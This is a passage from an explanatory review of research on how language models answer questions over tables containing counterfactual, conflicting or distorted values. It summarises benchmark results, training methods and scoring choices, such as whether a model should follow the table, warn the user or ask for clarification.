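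Bussotti and colleagues trained one version of a RoBERTa model on about 5,000 Tenet examples and another on human-written ones. They tested both on 1,000 statements about altered Wikipedia tables, where the right verdict contradicts the real facts. The Tenet version scored 65% and the other 64%, a difference that could easily be chance. The result only weakly supports their conclusion that Tenet's examples teach a model to use the table instead of its memory.

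The difference was larger on tables from outside Wikipedia, at 84% and 77%. This is better evidence of generalisation to new schemas, since the topics and columns differ from those in training. However, the test had only about 150 statements, so a seven-point difference is about ten answers. The tables also contained no deliberately false facts, so the result doesn't show what the model would do if a new kind of table contradicted its memory.

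### Training on false facts from three sources

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains, in *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*. They made 10,130 questions that each require a table, a text and a knowledge graph, with one fact replaced in each. In one example, the table lists the men's pole vault as the event in which the athlete Chuhei Nambu won gold on 4 August. The text names Bill Graber of the United States as the winner of that event, and the graph lists Saint Lucia as the country he represents in sport. The model has to follow all three links to reach Saint Lucia.

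OpenAI's GPT-5 reached Graber, then gave the United States as the country listed for him in the graph. This could have come from its training data or from the text. Its final answer was "Bill Graber", which didn't answer the question. Over the whole test, GPT-5 averaged 76.80%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest average of the 14 models at 85.18%.

Chu and colleagues then trained four small models on 8,106 of the questions. Their method, ORLF, adds trainable vectors that carry information between the sources, and it numbers the words in each source separately so that the order of the sources matters less. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with two earlier methods. These are the average exact-match scores on 1,012 test questions:

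| Model | No extra training | Better of the two earlier methods | ORLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.28% | 87.89% | 90.72% |
| GLM-4-9B | 44.49% | 87.28% | 90.78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.56% | 94.70% | 96.17% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.97% | 96.17% | 96.00% |

After training, all four small models scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of the gain came from the training questions rather than from ORLF, since the earlier methods did nearly as well as ORLF and slightly better on Mistral-7B. The models' reasoning improved too. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B's intermediate steps rose from 20.46% to 83.61%, so it hadn't just learned how to phrase the final answer.

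The test questions use different chains of facts from the training questions. Each chain produces two questions, one in each direction, and the sizes of the training and test sets are consistent with keeping both questions in the same set. If they were kept together, the models couldn't have seen the test chains in training, and the gains extend to new false values.

But every chain has the same form, with one replacement in the table, one in the text and one in the graph. A model could improve by learning to follow this pattern through a prompt of about 8,000 tokens (word pieces), without relying any less on memory. Chu and colleagues have no matching questions with true facts, so their results can't show whether the counterfactual gap shrank. Running the trained models on both halves of ContraTable would test this with a new schema and a different kind of edit. It would also show whether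 training on false facts had made the models worse with true ones.

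## When a model should doubt the table

A strict counterfactual test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the table. If the table lists Paris as Spain's capital, a model that answers Madrid fails. Outside a test, the person asking might want to know that the table is wrong. Part of a counterfactual gap could therefore come from models that notice a false value and respond sensibly.

### Should the table always win?

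Wang and Liu argue that in database applications the supplied tables should be the source of truth. Database software answers only from the stored data, so people who replace it with a language model will probably expect the same. ContraTable's prompt also includes an instruction to use only the tables, so a model that answers "Madrid" fails to follow instructions as well as failing to match the table.

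Such an instruction can make a large difference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five models on 100 false sentences, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and changed only the instruction. When the prompt told them to answer only from the document, all five gave the false answer practically every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. But each sentence stated the answer outright, so the near-perfect results under the document-only instruction may not extend to questions that need joins.

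The case against always relying on the table is that real tables contain errors, and their users often don't know where. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that a model should always rely on the supplied text. In some of their tasks, the model had to ignore a passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. So a model can also rely too much on its input, especially when a false value looks ordinary, as most values in counterfactual tables do.

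### Nineteen ways to edit a file

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, tested whether models notice when their data can't support an answer. They took questions about spreadsheets and CSV files that had a clear answer, and edited the files in 19 ways:

| Correct response | Type of edit | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or ask for clarification | Remove evidence (5 edits) | A necessary column, value or file disappears, or data needed for a later step, or the labels that show what the values refer to |
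| Refuse or ask for clarification | Add a conflict (2 edits) | One fact gets two different values, or two different columns get the same header |
| Give the same answer as before | Change the form (9 edits) | For example, the rows move, the units change or one table becomes several linked ones |
| Give the same answer as before | Add irrelevant data (3 edits) | Similar-looking columns appear, or rows marked as not being real observations |

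Language models made the edits and ten experts checked them, leaving 1,205 questions that no longer had a supported answer and 1,135 that still did. The tested models could run code on the files.

On the unanswerable questions, a judge model gave one point for a refusal or a request for clarification that identified the problem. It gave half a point if the model noticed the problem but answered anyway, and nothing otherwise. On the answerable questions, the researchers counted how often an edit broke an answer that the model had previously got right. These are the averages over the two sets of source questions:

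| Model | Score on unanswerable questions (higher is better) | Answers broken by harmless edits (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.21% | 13.23% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.92% | 11.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.58% | 9.10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.16% | 13.17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.10% | 10.56% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.50% | 36.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.98% | 12.04% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.04% | 16.79% |

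GPT-5.5 was the best at recognising unanswerable questions, but it still scored zero on about two thirds of them, and it ranked sixth on the other measure. Of the edits meant to be harmless, adding rows marked as not real observations, such as totals or simulated records, hurt each of the eight models most.

The models detected missing data far more often than contradictions. The average score across all eight models was 16.49% when evidence was missing and 0.46% when it conflicted. One file recorded how many range hoods a company had launched, and the edit added a second record for the same hood model and barcodes, with a quantity of 25 instead of 43. The true total was 1,151 if 43 was right and 1,133 if 25 was right. Claude Sonnet 5 added up the whole column, so its total included both quantities.

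Noticing a conflict didn't always help either. In another file, two columns had the header "Total Score". GPT-5.5 found that they differed in 399 rows, then used the first because the software had added a suffix to the second one's name. It reported that 58.48% of staff were high performers, while the second column would have given 69.79%.

Some of the low scores reflect a strict standard. When one supplier's transaction amount was blank, a Gemini model averaged the other 20 amounts without comment. Shi and colleagues count this as a failure, but many analysts would also skip the blank, ideally with a note. Shi and colleagues report that a prompt warning about such problems raised the scores, especially for stronger models, but the scores stayed low.

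The benchmark tests conflicts within the files, and its rules forbid using outside knowledge to settle them. It doesn't cover a table that wrongly lists Paris, once, as Spain's capital, because nothing else in the file contradicts that entry. A model might notice this error more easily than the duplicate range hoods because it already knows the right answer, or it might not check the table against what it knows.

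### Tables that need repair

*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models can repair a damaged table before answering. Experts wrote questions about 50 small tables and distorted each table in a way a person could easily spot and undo. The correct answer was still the one from the undamaged table.

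In 22 tables, the distortion affected the meaning. One of these tables had the headers for systolic and diastolic blood pressure swapped, which a reader can detect because systolic pressure is higher than diastolic. In the other 28 tables, the distortion affected the layout, for example by sliding a column down so that its values no longer lined up with their rows.

These are the accuracies when the models received the table as text. The three GPT models could also run code:

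| Model | Original tables | Distorted, no warning | Distorted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 78% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74% | 60% | 54% |

The warning was an instruction to correct any inconsistencies in the table before analysing it. With it, GPT-5.1 got seven more tables right, GPT-5.2 got one more, and DeepSeek got three fewer. A question counted as correct if any of three attempts was right, so a user who asks once should expect lower accuracy.

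Dutta and colleagues conclude that language models lack an inherent ability to detect and correct subtle distortions. That is too strong for GPT-5.2, which got 78% of the distorted tables right without being warned about the distortions. When it succeeded, it had usually repaired the table before answering, except when it received the table as an image. GPT-5.2 did worse on tables with a distorted layout (68% right) than on those with distorted meaning (91%). Models often deleted misaligned columns and empty cells instead of moving the values back.

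The researchers also built a larger set of 506 distorted tables, on which a warning helped with some errors but not others. The warning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 79% when some characters had been replaced with look-alikes, such as S in place of 5. When values were in the wrong rows, accuracy was 36% with or without the warning.

Neither set replaces a fact with a false but believable one. The scoring is also the opposite of a counterfactual test's, because a model gets credit for rejecting what the table appears to show.

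Finding an error and answering correctly are separate skills. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 154 questions about faulty tables. They marked every relevant error in one version and repaired the table in another. When the models could run code, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 points higher with the repaired tables than with the marked ones. The markers may have caused some of this difference, since they were inside the cells and turned numbers into text that a program had to clean up.

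The position of the errors also affected how often GPT-5 Mini found them. It found all of them in 43.9% of cases when the faulty rows were near the top of the table, and in 60.6% when Zhang and colleagues moved the same rows to near the bottom. The position of Spain's row could likewise affect whether a model warns that the capital listed is false.

### Paris as the capital of Spain

Suppose a user supplies a table that lists Paris as Spain's capital and asks, "What is the capital of Spain?" Here are four possible responses, with their scores in a strict counterfactual test and on Shi and colleagues' scale for unanswerable questions:

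| Response | Strict counterfactual score | Error-detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, with a warning that the real capital is Madrid | 1 | 0.5 |
| A request to clarify whether the user wants the table's value or the real one | 0 | 1 |

If Dutta and colleagues treated the false capital as damage to be repaired, their approach would give yet another result, with Madrid as the correct answer.

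The error-detection scale arguably scores a request for clarification too highly. For a question this simple, answering "Paris" with a warning gives the user both facts without a second exchange.

The right response also depends on the rest of the table. If Paris is also listed as France's capital and all the other capitals are correct, Spain's entry is probably a mistake. If every country is listed with another country's capital, someone has probably changed the capitals on purpose, and a warning about each one would be a nuisance.

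Now suppose two models each answer 100 questions of this kind, all about false values:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Table's value, no warning | 90 | 15 |
| Real-world value, no warning | 10 | 5 |
| Table's value, with a warning | 0 | 50 |
| Request for clarification | 0 | 30 |
| **Strict counterfactual score** | **90%** | **65%** |
| **Error-detection score** | **0%** | **55%** |

Model A scores higher on the strict measure, and Model B scores higher on error detection. If both models answered every question correctly with the original tables, the counterfactual gap would be 10 points for Model A and 35 for Model B. Model B would seem to rely more on memory, even though it silently replaced the table's value half as often as Model A did. Most of Model B's gap would come from asking the user what they wanted.

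Error-detection scores can also mislead, because a model that asked for clarification about every table would score 100% on these questions and be useless in practice. Researchers therefore need to include true tables and count how often the model questions them.

### Tests without the ambiguity

One solution is to tell the model that the tables describe a hypothetical world and that its answer should follow them. Madrid is then clearly wrong, and the model has no reason to ask for clarification. ContraTable's prompt does this only partly, because it doesn't mention that the values may be deliberately false. For a fair comparison, the original tables need the same statement.

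The statement might not change the results much. When Kochelka and colleagues told models to treat false data as authoritative, the scores barely changed, though the task only required restating the data. The statement also makes the test less like ordinary use, since people rarely say that their data might be false.

Another solution is to score the answer and the warning separately. "Paris, but this looks like an error because Spain's capital is Madrid" would get full marks for both reading the table and detecting the error. Sun and colleagues used a similar idea in tasks that required the model to report both the passage's answer and its own. However, asking for both answers also cues the model to look for a conflict. To find out whether models warn users unprompted, researchers have to keep the original prompt and check the responses for warnings.

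Researchers can also avoid the problem by using fictional entities. If a table lists Tarsin as the capital of Velmora, an invented country, the model has no reason to correct it, so any wrong answer is a failure to read the table or to reason from it.

A model could correctly report the capital of Velmora, a fictional country, and still answer Madrid when a table lists Paris as the capital of Spain. A fictional table also can't show whether the model would warn a user about a false fact, because nothing in the table contradicts real-world facts. It can only test how the model handles errors that are visible in the table itself, such as two capitals for Velmora or a president whose death date is earlier than his birth date.
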